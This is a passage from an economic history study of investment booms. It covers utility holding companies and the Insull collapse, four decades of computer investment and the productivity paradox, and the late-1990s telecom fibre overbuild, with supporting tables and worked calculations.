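*Holding companies*, whose main assets are shares in other companies, raised much of the money. They were useful because small local utilities were often unreliable and had trouble raising capital. Gould quotes a description of the early days at a plant in Steubenville, where demand peaked on Saturday nights and overloaded the turbines, eventually destroying one. To keep the business district lit, the operators sometimes had to cut off all the other circuits. A holding company could link such plants so they could back each other up, and could sell shares to investors who would never have bought into a single small-town utility. David and Wright include the flow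 of capital into holding companies among the changes that helped make electricity cheaper.

Holding companies also let their founders control a great deal of property with very little money. Suppose an operating company owns $100 million of power stations and lines, paid for with $60 million of bonds and $40 million of voting shares. A holding company buys half of the shares for $20 million, which is enough for control if the other shares are widely scattered. It raises that $20 million in the same proportions, with $12 million of bonds and $8 million of voting shares. A top company then buys half of the holding company's shares for $4 million, which it raises with $2.4 million of bonds and $1.6 million of voting shares. Anyone who owns half of the top company's shares, worth $800,000, now controls the $100 million of power stations and lines.

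Suppose also that all the bonds pay 5 per cent, and that each company pays out all its profits. The table shows what shareholders at each level earn on their money as the operating company's earnings fall.

| Operating company's earnings before interest | Return to its shareholders | Return to holding company's shareholders | Return to top company's shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.0 million | 10% | 17.5% | 36% |
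| $5.6 million | 6.5% | 9% | 14% |
| $4.2 million | 3% | 0% | None: the company cannot pay its bondholders |

In good times, the top company looks like a very good investment. When earnings fall by 40 per cent, the operating company still pays its interest and makes a small profit. But the holding company above it has nothing left for its shareholders after paying interest, so the top company receives no income and defaults.

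### Insull's collapse and the 1935 law

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, ran Commonwealth Edison in Chicago and a group of utilities that stretched across much of the country. In 1928 and 1929 he set up two investment companies to hold shares in the group and protect his control of it. In 1930 the group borrowed heavily to buy out a rival financier, Cyrus Eaton, who had built up a large stake.

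The banks took shares in Insull's companies as security for their loans. As share prices fell, the banks demanded more shares, until the investment companies had none left to pledge. In April 1932 both investment companies went into receivership, as did Middle West Utilities, the group's largest holding company. Many small investors lost their savings. Insull fled to Greece but was brought back and tried in 1934, and the jury acquitted him of fraud. Commonwealth Edison, the operating company that supplied Chicago's electricity, stayed solvent.

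Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Utility holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, which gained the power to supervise the securities they issued. The Act also required the commission to break up sprawling groups, generally leaving each with a single connected system, and to allow no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. The chain in the example has two, so it would have met that limit, although the commission could still have objected to how little money was needed to control the utility.

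### Share prices and electricity use after 1929

Utility shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value between their 1929 peak and their 1932 low, but electricity sales fell much less. The table shows Ulmer's investment figures alongside Gould's index of sales. Where net investment is negative, utilities were not replacing all the equipment they wore out.

| Year | Gross investment ($ million) | Net investment ($ million) | Electricity sales (1929 = 100) |
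|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 384 | 199 | 46 |
| 1924 | 792 | 569 | 59 |
| 1926 | 670 | 422 | 76 |
| 1928 | 650 | 377 | 90 |
| 1929 | 699 | 399 | 100 |
| 1930 | 769 | 468 | 99 |
| 1931 | 469 | 164 | 95 |
| 1932 | 234 | −59 | 86 |
| 1933 | 129 | −168 | 89 |
| 1934 | 140 | −181 | 96 |
| 1935 | 187 | −136 | 105 |
| 1936 | 292 | −40 | 120 |
| 1937 | 454 | 93 | 131 |

Electricity sales fell by 14 per cent from 1929 to 1932 but had passed their old peak by 1935. Gould also calculates an index that gives more weight to electricity sold at higher prices. It fell by only 7 per cent because households and small shops, which paid much more per kilowatt-hour than large factories, cut back less.

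Investment and share prices did not rise together. Spending on plant peaked in 1924, was lower in 1928 and 1929 while the stock market soared, and rose in 1930 after the crash. This suggests that the share boom was not driving construction. Holding companies spent much of the money they raised on shares in existing utilities, which changed who owned the power stations but did not add new ones.

Share prices may still have reflected real technical progress. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, Nicholas (2008) studied how the stock market valued companies' patentable inventions between 1910 and 1939. Investors valued them much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and Nicholas concludes that innovation was an important driver of the rise in share prices in the late 1920s. The crash did not significantly lower the value of inventions relative to buildings and machines, which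 counts against the idea that investors had been especially foolish about new technology.

Nicholas's argument does not rule out a bubble, because investors could have overvalued both inventions and machines. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, examines American patents issued from 1926 to 2010 and finds that speculation raises the market value of inventions without a matching change in their real results. High patent prices in 1929 are therefore weaker evidence of the patents' worth than they first seem. Nicholas's argument is also less relevant to utility holding companies, which mainly owned shares in other companies and had few inventions to value.

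### Whether there were too many power stations

The best test of an overshoot is how much of the equipment was in use. Gould gives the electricity that utilities generated and the horsepower of the turbines and engines that drove their generators. Dividing the electricity generated by what those machines could have produced at full power all year gives a rough utilisation rate of 30 per cent in 1922, 32 per cent in 1927, 25 per cent in 1932 and 37 per cent in 1937.

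These rates are low even in good years because a utility needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, plus a reserve. Utilities also kept some old, otherwise idle machines for peaks in demand. But between 1927 and 1932, capacity grew by 34 per cent and output by only 7 per cent, so utilities had more equipment than they needed in 1932.

The surplus did not last long. Utilities cut their spending by 83 per cent between 1930 and 1933 and let demand catch up. Output rose by 52 per cent between 1932 and 1937, while capacity rose by only 5 per cent. By 1937, utilities were working their equipment harder than they had in the 1920s, even though the American economy had not fully recovered.

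The private utilities' capital stock, adjusted for prices and depreciation, did not pass its level at the start of 1932 until 1948, but the overhang did not necessarily last that long. The war held back construction for part of that time, and federal dams and other public projects, which Ulmer's figures leave out, supplied some of the new demand.

The utilities might not have had surplus capacity without the Depression. Their sales had grown by more than 10 per cent a year between 1923 and 1929. If sales had grown by just 2.6 per cent a year after that, the equipment in place in 1932 would have been used as heavily as it was in 1927. So if the rest of the economy had merely slowed down, the utilities could have been far too optimistic about demand and still not have overbuilt.

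This calculation favours the utilities in two ways. They stopped most of their building once the Depression set in, and would have had more capacity by 1932 if sales had kept growing. Some of the demand in 1929 also came from factories that were busy because of the wider boom, so the growth of the 1920s might not have lasted even without so severe a collapse. Nor does utilisation show whether the power stations earned enough to cover their cost. Judging that would require the profits of the operating companies, separated from the losses of the holding companies above them.

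## Computers, 1955 to 1995: four decades of rising investment without one great crash

American businesses increased their spending on computers and software every year from 1960 to 1995. Several computer makers failed in that time and some of their investors lost heavily, but there was no collapse like the railroad crash of 1873 or the 83 per cent cut in utilities' spending after 1930. The computer is therefore the best evidence that a general-purpose technology can spread through an economy without one great boom and bust.

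### Investment from the mainframe to the desktop

The computers businesses bought in the 1950s and 1960s were mostly *mainframes*, large machines that needed their own air-conditioned room and specialist staff. In 1971 Intel introduced the microprocessor, which made much smaller computers possible, and by the late 1980s many secretaries and shipping clerks had a computer on their desk.

The table adds the BEA's figures for business investment in computers to its figures for software. The shares use GDP from the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*.

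| Year | Computers ($ billion) | Software ($ billion) | Both as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06% |
| 1965 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.25% |
| 1970 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.47% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.50% |
| 1980 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 0.78% |
| 1985 | 33.7 | 23.8 | 1.33% |
| 1990 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 1.41% |
| 1995 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 1.72% |

The share hardly grew in the early 1970s, nearly tripled over the next ten years, and then its growth slowed again. By 1995 it was more than twice the share private electric utilities reached in 1929, but less than a quarter of the share British railways reached in 1847.

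Computers were also getting cheaper, so the amount of computing that businesses bought grew much faster than their spending on it. Adjusted for prices, computers' share of American equipment investment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 per cent in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### Share booms and shakeouts

In the early 1960s, investors were so keen on electronics that some companies added "-tronics" to their names to sell shares. Electronics shares fell sharply in 1962, but business spending on computers and software rose by a third that year and doubled in 1963.

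The personal computer brought a more serious shakeout. Osborne, which made an early portable computer, went bankrupt in 1983, and Texas Instruments stopped making home computers the same year. Companies that made hard disk drives had attracted even more speculation. According to a passage quoted by the investing blog Novel Investor, venture capitalists financed 43 drive makers between 1977 and 1984, and in mid-1983 the stock market valued twelve of them at over $5 billion in total. *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) revisits a 1985 study that blamed overeager financing for turning the promising disk drive industry into a very bad investment.

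Too many companies had entered the computer industry, but that did not mean businesses owned too many computers. Businesses kept buying them, and their spending on computers rose by 32 per cent in 1984 and 7 per cent in 1985, then fell by 1 per cent in 1986.

The largest fall in computer spending came later, a drop of 12.5 per cent between 1989 and 1991. Software spending rose by 20 per cent over the same two years, so combined spending still grew, although it slipped from 1.48 to 1.40 per cent of GDP.

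### Solow's productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

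This became known as the *productivity paradox*. It combines two puzzles, why productivity growth slowed and why computers did not speed it up again. Computers are unlikely to have caused the slowdown, at least at first, because businesses spent only 0.3 per cent of GDP on computers and software in 1966.

Some economists thought the statistics were wrong. If official figures overstate inflation, they understate output growth. A government commission estimated in the 1990s that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David shows that adding the full 1.1 points to productivity growth after 1966 would raise it only to about 1.1 per cent, still below the earlier rate. That correction is too generous, because it assumes that the statistics had no such error before 1966.

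The growth of services, whose output is hard to measure, also explains little of the slowdown in output per hour, less than 12 per cent according to David.

New products are a more promising explanation. Statisticians often wait to include a product in a price index until it has a substantial market, and by then its price may already have fallen a long way. David roughly calculates that new products rose from about 9 to 46 per cent of the goods in American supermarkets between the mid-1970s and 1992. Computers made it cheaper to design and keep track of so many products, so some of the benefits of computers may be missing from the statistics.

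Evidence from individual companies was more encouraging. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Is Information Systems Spending Productive* (1993), concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991 among the firms they studied. Their later paper, *Paradox Lost*, suggests that computers may improve the quality or variety of a firm's products in ways that national statistics do not measure.

David's preferred explanation is that businesses needed time to reorganise, as factories had when they adopted electric motors. They had to train workers, change how they were managed and abandon failed experiments. This explanation fits the history of electricity well, but it is hard to test while the change is under way, because disappointing productivity figures can always be read as a sign that the benefits are yet to come. David also accepts that nothing guaranteed those benefits.

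### How growth accounting works

A simpler explanation is that there were too few computers to make much difference. Economists check this with *growth accounting*, which divides output growth among its sources:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

The calculation uses income shares because, in a competitive market, the income from a machine should roughly equal what it adds to output. If income from computers is 1 per cent of national income, 10 per cent more computers should raise output by about 0.1 per cent.

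Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, uses figures for 1974 to 1990, when the American stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year and earned about 1.0 per cent of income. Its contribution to growth was

1.0% × 28.8% = 0.29 percentage points a year

Even extremely fast growth in computers added less than a third of a percentage point to economic growth. This helps explain the second of Solow's puzzles, but not why productivity growth had slowed.

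### Steam, electricity and information technology compared

Crafts applied the same method to earlier technologies. The table gives total contributions, including productivity gains in making the new equipment. Information technology here covers communication equipment as well as computers and software.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
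|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Information technology, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |

Steam added very little to economic growth until the railways, which account for most of its contribution after 1830. By 1990, information technology had already contributed more than steam, and at least as much as electricity had over a similar period. Crafts concludes that the real mystery is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

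Electricity was ahead only in the 1920s, because of *spillovers*, the productivity gains that a technology brings to the firms using it beyond what its equipment earns. Crafts uses an estimate that giving each machine its own motor added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 per cent of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points a year across the whole economy. Nobody had reliably measured these spillovers from information technology, so Crafts counts none.

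The comparison slightly favours information technology, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality but did not do this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that these adjustments add nearly 0.2 points to information technology's contribution. Without them, that contribution would be about the same as electricity's from 1899 to 1929.

Growth accounting cannot show whether businesses overinvested, though, because it assumes that computers earned a normal return. If a company bought a thousand computers and left them in their boxes, growth accountants would still count them as adding to output, and the waste would show up as lower total factor productivity. Total factor productivity was barely growing at the time, so widespread waste is possible.

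### Whether businesses bought too many computers

Morrison and Berndt (1991), in *Assessing the Productivity of Information Technology Equipment in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, tried to measure the return on high-tech equipment instead of assuming it. They used data from fourteen industries to estimate how much a little more of this equipment, including computers, communication equipment, scientific instruments and photocopiers, would save in labour, energy and materials. They compared that saving with the cost of owning the equipment, including interest and depreciation.

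For each extra dollar of cost, the equipment saved an average of $0.65 in 1971, $1.16 in 1976, $0.91 in 1981 and $0.90 in 1986. A figure below $1 means firms had bought too much. They seem to have overinvested in the mid-1980s, but by less than in 1971, when hardly anyone was talking about a computer glut.

The estimates behind these averages vary implausibly widely between industries. In 1986 the estimated saving was $4.96 in the machinery industry and minus $1.80 in furniture, where more equipment apparently raised other costs. Leaving out the five industries with the most extreme results lowers the average to $0.79. The data exclude companies' head offices and marketing departments, where computers may have been more useful than in factories.

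Using data up to 1991, Morrison Paul (1997) again found overinvestment in the mid to late 1980s. But by the end of the decade, returns and falling prices had more than justified the high investment in industries making non-durable goods, and the ratio of benefits to costs was improving in other industries. If there was an overshoot, it was fairly mild and lasted only a few years in many industries.

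### The electricity and computer eras side by side

Jovanovic and Rousseau looked for broader similarities between electricity and information technology. They start each era when the technology reaches 1 per cent adoption in the median industry and end it when adoption levels off. They measured electricity by its share of factory horsepower, which gives a start of 1894, and information technology by its share of the capital stock, which gives 1971.

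| | Electricity | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Era | 1894 to about 1929 | 1971 onwards, still spreading in 2003 |
| Fall in price, relative to consumer prices | To about a tenth | To about a ten-thousandth |
| Productivity growth early on | Slower than before | Slower than before, by a wider margin |
| New stock market listings | Surged from 1895 to 1929 | Surged after 1977 |
| Share prices early on | No sudden fall | Fell in 1973 and 1974 |

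Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that electricity spread faster than computers, but their industrial figures exaggerate the difference because nearly all of a factory's machines can run on electricity, while computers could never make up nearly all of its equipment. Their household figures are easier to compare. Between 1894 and 1929, the share of American homes with electricity rose to nearly 70 per cent, and personal computers were spreading at about the same speed.

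The surges in listings suggest that new companies were important in both eras. Jovanovic and Rousseau argue that a new company can adopt a technology more easily because it has no money invested in the old one, and that the best ideas are too valuable to keep off the market for long. Intel, founded in 1968, listed its shares after four years, while Hewlett-Packard, founded between the two eras in 1938, took 23. However, industries with more new listings did not adopt either technology significantly more.

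Computers may have contributed to the fall in share prices in 1973 and 1974. Jovanovic and Rousseau discuss the theory that investors realised computers would make established companies' equipment and methods less valuable, and marked down those companies' shares before most of the investment had happened. This would be almost the opposite of an overshoot. Prices fell further in industries that later invested heavily in information technology, which supports the theory, but the oil crisis of 1973 is an obvious alternative explanation for much of the fall.

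### Why there was no single great overshoot

Computers have short working lives, which makes a correction milder. Morrison and Berndt report that high-tech equipment lost 14 to 17 per cent of its value a year in three large industries, compared with about 4 per cent for buildings and other structures. Suppose firms expand their stock of equipment by 15 per cent a year and then decide they have enough. If the equipment also loses 15 per cent a year, half of their purchases were replacements, so their orders fall by half. If it loses only 4 per cent, their orders fall by almost four-fifths. Firms can still buy too much short-lived equipment, but their suppliers lose fewer orders when the expansion stops.

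Falling prices gave companies a reason not to buy computers too far ahead of demand. If a company will need another computer in two years and prices fall by 20 per cent a year, it can spend $100,000 on it now or $64,000 then. A railway company that waits, by contrast, may find that a rival has taken the best route.

Lower prices also kept creating new uses. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, computer prices fell by about two-thirds between 1960 and 1963, while spending on computers almost quadrupled, so businesses were buying about eleven times as much computing. Software prices fell by only 9 per cent over the same period, according to the bureau, but spending on software still more than tripled. Cheap computers probably raised the demand for software, but falling prices alone can't explain why spending on both kept growing.

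Who bought the computers also mattered. A company buying a computer to run its payroll knows how many employees it has, whereas a railway has to guess how many people will travel. When thousands of companies make their own decisions, some will buy too much and others too little. Morrison and Berndt's figures for 1986 fit this pattern, with eight industries overinvesting and six underinvesting, but in 1971 twelve of the fourteen had overinvested. That overinvestment may have gone unnoticed because computers were still a small part of the economy.

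The bust happened among disk-drive makers. They belonged to the same industry and had the same falling prices, but they were investing outside investors' money to meet other people's demand, and they were all competing for the same customers. This is only one case, but it suggests that short lives and falling prices are not enough to prevent a bust when many suppliers bet on the same forecast.

Most early computers did not need a shared network. A mainframe could calculate wages even if no other company owned one, so businesses could stop buying whenever they had enough. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that information technology depended much more on the number of other users once the internet arrived. After 1995, telecommunications companies spent heavily on networks to carry traffic they expected others to send, and the computer boom began to look more like the railway boom.

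## The internet and telecom networks, 1995 to 2003: the best-documented overshoot

Publicly traded American telecommunications companies spent $47 billion on networks and equipment in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and $49 billion in 2002. Economists can follow this boom closely because the companies had to publish their accounts and because two researchers at AT&T measured internet traffic during the construction. The researchers found that traffic was growing far more slowly than the industry believed. Other American businesses also bought computers and software very quickly in these years, but there is much less evidence that they bought too much.

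### New carriers after the 1996 Act

In the early 1990s most American homes could get local telephone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition and required the established companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals. Many new local carriers started up as a result. Other companies built *long-haul* networks, which carry data between cities as pulses of light through glass strands called optical fibre.

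Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997. They attribute it to changes in regulation and technology, which also made the industry's future unusually hard to forecast.

The spending totals come from *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms 2004), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study that adds up figures from company accounts. Spending peaked at $121 billion, about 1.2 per cent of American GDP, compared with 0.7 per cent for private electric utilities in 1929 and 7.3 per cent for British railways in 1847. The peak figure slightly overstates American investment because some of the companies also built networks abroad.

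### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

Internet traffic surged in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online. In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimate that traffic on the main American long-distance links, or *backbones*, rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996. After that it roughly doubled each year, as it had in the early 1990s. Their earlier paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), had already estimated growth of about 100 per cent a year.

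The industry preferred a much higher figure for traffic growth. In 1997 the chief scientist of UUNet, which ran the largest internet backbone, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), Dreazen found that government reports containing the figure relied on a single source, UUNet's parent company WorldCom.

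Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles almost eleven times and grows by a factor of about 2,000, while traffic that doubles once a year grows by a factor of 8. The table applies both rates to 3,250 terabytes a month, the middle of Coffman and Odlyzko's range for December 1997.

| | Growth over three years | Terabytes a month in December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | About 2,000 times | 6.4 million |
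| Doubling every year | 8 times | 26,000 |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate | 5 to 14 times | 20,000 to 35,000 |

Anyone who planned for the faster rate in 1997 would have expected more than 200 times the traffic that arrived. Coffman and Odlyzko also show that the claim was absurd. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night. Most households had dial-up modems, which could receive about a ninetieth of that.

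### Why the claim survived

Part of the trouble was that people confused traffic with capacity. WorldCom officials told Dreazen that the figure had referred to the capacity of UUNet's network, which was growing extremely fast. Odlyzko found a transcript of a conference talk in which a questioner asked John Sidgmore, a senior WorldCom executive, about the growth of traffic. Sidgmore answered about the growth of capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. A forecast based on capacity is circular because it looks better as carriers build more.

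In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list what they had believed at the time about the claimed rate of traffic growth. According to his summary (Odlyzko 2010), people who had joined the industry late or worked at small companies often took the claim seriously, since their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but they did not say so publicly. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful to anyone asking for a bigger budget.

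AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. In a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its managers that traffic was actually about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the company was gaining market share, yet many people in the meeting seemed disappointed.

Investors also heard that the exact growth rate hardly mattered, because people would use whatever capacity was available. In 1998 Jack Grubman, a leading Wall Street telecom analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always gets filled. That spring JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link and announced that users were quickly filling it. Coffman and Odlyzko checked JANET's daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

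An accurate traffic forecast would not have been enough to predict revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that internet access brought in less than $25 billion in the United States in 2000, while mobile phones brought in about twice as much from a tiny fraction of the traffic. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 per cent in each of the two years before September 2002. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its prices fell by 65 per cent would have lost 30 per cent of its revenue.

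Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, made this mistake. In its business plan, the company assumed that traffic would double each year, which was about right. It also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they got them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

### How many networks there really were

According to Doms, the United States had 143,000 miles of fibre routes in 1996 and 320,000 in 2000. About five long-haul companies served Chicago in 1990, and twenty did a decade later. By then, twenty also served Minneapolis, a much smaller city.

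Doms gives several reasons why companies built so much. A network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two separate networks that reach ten each, so companies had reason to build large networks. Each company also hoped to finish before its rivals and win their customers. That hope can be reasonable for one company, but when ten companies act on it, they can end up duplicating much of each other's work.

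But many of these networks ran through the same trenches. A company with a trench could sell *indefeasible rights of use*, which are leases, usually for 20 years, on space in its ducts or on some of its fibre. If one company dug a 1,000-mile route and sold such rights to two others, all three could advertise a 1,000-mile network. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, used company filings, press releases and network maps to separate the miles that companies owned from those they leased or swapped.

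| National networks | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total route miles advertised | 104,444 | 396,125 |
| Route miles owned | 100,943 | 210,516 |
| Share owned | 97% | 53% |

The networks' advertised mileage almost quadrupled, while the mileage they owned only doubled. XO Communications owned none of its 16,000-mile national network. Leasing also made it easier to leave the industry. EPIK, a Florida company, cut its network from 11,500 miles to 1,244 in one year by retreating to its home state.

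Hogendorn concludes that the leases and swaps were excessive but the physical construction was not. The claim about leases and swaps is convincing, because nineteen national competitors drove prices down much further than eight or so would have. The claim about construction is harder to accept, because by Hogendorn's figures the telecom industry's revenue per owned mile, after inflation, fell by 39 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Companies built less than the number of networks implies, but the mileage they owned still grew much faster than their revenue.

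### Debt and vendor lending

Telecom companies owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash, according to a figure from The Economist cited in *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's *World Development Report*. The lenders included some of the companies' own suppliers. Lucent, a leading American maker of telephone equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young local carrier that used much of its money to buy equipment from Lucent.

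Such *vendor lending* makes demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a manufacturer sells $100 million of switches to a new carrier and lends it the whole price. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales, and its shareholders may conclude that carriers are expanding. But the carrier has paid with the manufacturer's own money. If the carrier fails, the manufacturer loses both the loan and the customer, and the second-hand switches compete with its new ones. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

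### The crash

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. Level 3, one of the largest builders of long-haul networks, survived, but its shares lost more than 95 per cent of their value. The World Bank report counts 23 telecom bankruptcies. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time, and followed the discovery of billions of dollars of false accounting.

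Capital spending by listed telecom companies fell by 60 per cent in two years, somewhat less than electric utilities cut theirs after 1930. According to Doms, spending by the new local carriers fell by nearly 80 per cent. Long-haul companies' spending rose the most of any group, then fell the most. Corning, a glassmaker that supplied the industry, estimated that the world market for optical fibre halved in 2002 (Graydon 2003, *Optical fiber market waits to rebound*).

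### Dark fibre and what it cost

*Dark fibre* is installed optical cable that carries no traffic. The most famous statistic of the crash is that only 2.7 per cent of American fibre was in use in 2002. The World Bank report repeats it from Dreazen, who got it from the research firm TeleGeography. The Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (2001) had given a similar figure.

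Carriers replied that only *lit* fibre, which has lasers and switches at its ends, should count as supply. In September 2001 the consultancy TeleChoice and its client Williams, whose large network business went bankrupt in 2002, said that more than 63 per cent of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity, according to Photonics Media's *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001). The figure could be true even if most fibre was unlit, because a company can fill the few strands it has lit. But the company could also light more strands fairly quickly, so full routes did not mean that anyone needed to dig more trenches.

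The carriers were right that the share of dark fibre exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost comes from digging the trench. Suppose digging between two cities costs $40 million and each strand of fibre adds $50,000. A company that needs eight strands could lay eight for $40.4 million, or 96 for $44.8 million. If it lays 96 and never uses more than eight, 92 per cent of its fibre is dark, but the dark strands account for only 10 per cent of the cost. Laying the extra strands could still be a sensible precaution, since digging again would cost another $40 million.

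Each strand could also carry increasing amounts of data. Engineers had learned to send several colours of light down one strand at once, each carrying its own stream of data. In 1996 the best systems sent 8 streams of 2.5 gigabits a second, or 20 gigabits a second in total. By 2000 they could send 160 streams, or 400 gigabits a second. If traffic and the capacity of each strand both double every year, a company never has to light another strand, and the share of strands in use stays low however busy the network becomes.

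This improvement is a weaker excuse for the companies that dug new trenches. The capacity of the best equipment grew twentyfold between 1996 and 2000, while traffic grew 13- to 23-fold, so in principle carriers could have handled most of the growth by replacing the equipment at the ends of the strands they were already using. An unnecessary trench wasted at least $40 million in the example above, whereas adding an extra strand to an open trench wasted very little money.

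Despite the glut, many customers could not use the fibre under their own street because connecting their buildings to it cost so much. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that running fibre a few hundred feet from the street to an office building could cost $200,000. The price of fast connections had dropped by nearly two-thirds in three years, which made it even harder for carriers to earn that money back.

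### Doms on how much of the boom made sense

Telecom was part of a much wider boom. American businesses tripled their annual spending on computers, software and communications equipment between 1990 and 2000, to $402 billion. Doms tried to estimate how much of this businesses would have spent anyway, given what the equipment cost to own.

The calculation starts from the *user cost of capital*, which is what a company pays to use a piece of equipment for a year:

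user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation from age − rate of price change)

Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and each year the computer loses 10 per cent of its value through age while computer prices fall by 20 per cent. Using it for a year costs $1,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20), or $350. A year later, an identical new computer sells for $800, and a year's use costs $280. Companies should respond by buying more computers. An economic model maintained at the Federal Reserve estimates how many more, and how much companies would have to invest each year to reach that number.

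The table shows the growth in information technology investment, adjusted for prices, that the model predicted and the growth that occurred.

| Period | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1998, average per year | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| 1999 | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| 2001 | 7.9% | −7.8% |

The model accounts for nearly all the growth up to 1998. In 1999 and 2000, businesses invested more than it predicted. From 2001 they invested less, though the gap was quite small by the first half of 2003. So the cost of equipment explains most of the boom but not the bust. Later revisions to the official data made the fall in 2001 smaller, but investment still fell when the model had predicted an increase.

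Doms then looked for the companies responsible for the unexplained part. Online start-ups, the *dot-coms*, contributed very little to it. Venture capital outside health care and biotechnology rose from $18 billion in 1998 to $98 billion in 2000. If start-ups spent 5 per cent of it on information technology, they accounted for 4.5 per cent of the increase in such spending between 1999 and 2000, and 7.5 per cent of the fall over the next two years. Both shares would double if start-ups spent 10 per cent. A separate estimate based on employment puts the dot-coms' share of the fall at 13 per cent, which is still fairly small.

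Telecom companies mattered much more. Doms estimates that they accounted for most of the increase in information technology spending in 2000, over two-thirds of the fall in 2001 and nearly all of the further fall in 2002. The 2001 estimate assumes that telecom capital spending dropped by 20 per cent that year. Company accounts show a 25 per cent drop, but the Census Bureau recorded only 7 per cent. Using the Census figure would reduce telecom's share of the 2001 fall to about a quarter. Doms thinks that figure is probably too low, given the bankruptcies and the collapse in equipment makers' revenue.

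Some of the other swings may have come from companies replacing their computers sooner. The memory that Microsoft Office required rose from 2 to 64 megabytes between 1994 and 2000, so old machines soon became useless. When software requirements rose more slowly, companies could keep their computers longer. Whelan and Tevlin (2003), in *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s*, also find that faster replacement was an important part of the boom. Doms estimates that Y2K repairs played only a minor role, though it is hard to decide how much spending to count as Y2K spending.

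### McCarthy on which equipment and industries drove it

*What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (McCarthy 2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, breaks down growth in business equipment spending by type of equipment. The last three columns show how many percentage points each type added to or subtracted from total growth.

| Year | Growth in all equipment and software | Computers | Software | Communications equipment |
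|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14.9% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1999 | 9.7% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2000 | 5.2% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 2001 | −8.8% | −0.4 | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| 2002 | 3.3% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Computers and software led the boom in equipment spending in 1998 and 1999 but accounted for only about a tenth of the fall in 2001. Communications equipment made up only about an eighth of equipment spending, yet it accounted for well over half the growth in 2000 and 44 per cent of the fall in 2001. Most of the rest of the fall was in ordinary industrial and transport equipment, as one would expect in a recession.

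These figures allow for changes in price, which makes a big difference for computers. On Doms's figures, computer spending in dollars fell by 23 per cent in 2001, a very bad year for computer makers. But prices fell by 21 per cent, so businesses bought only 3.5 per cent less computing.

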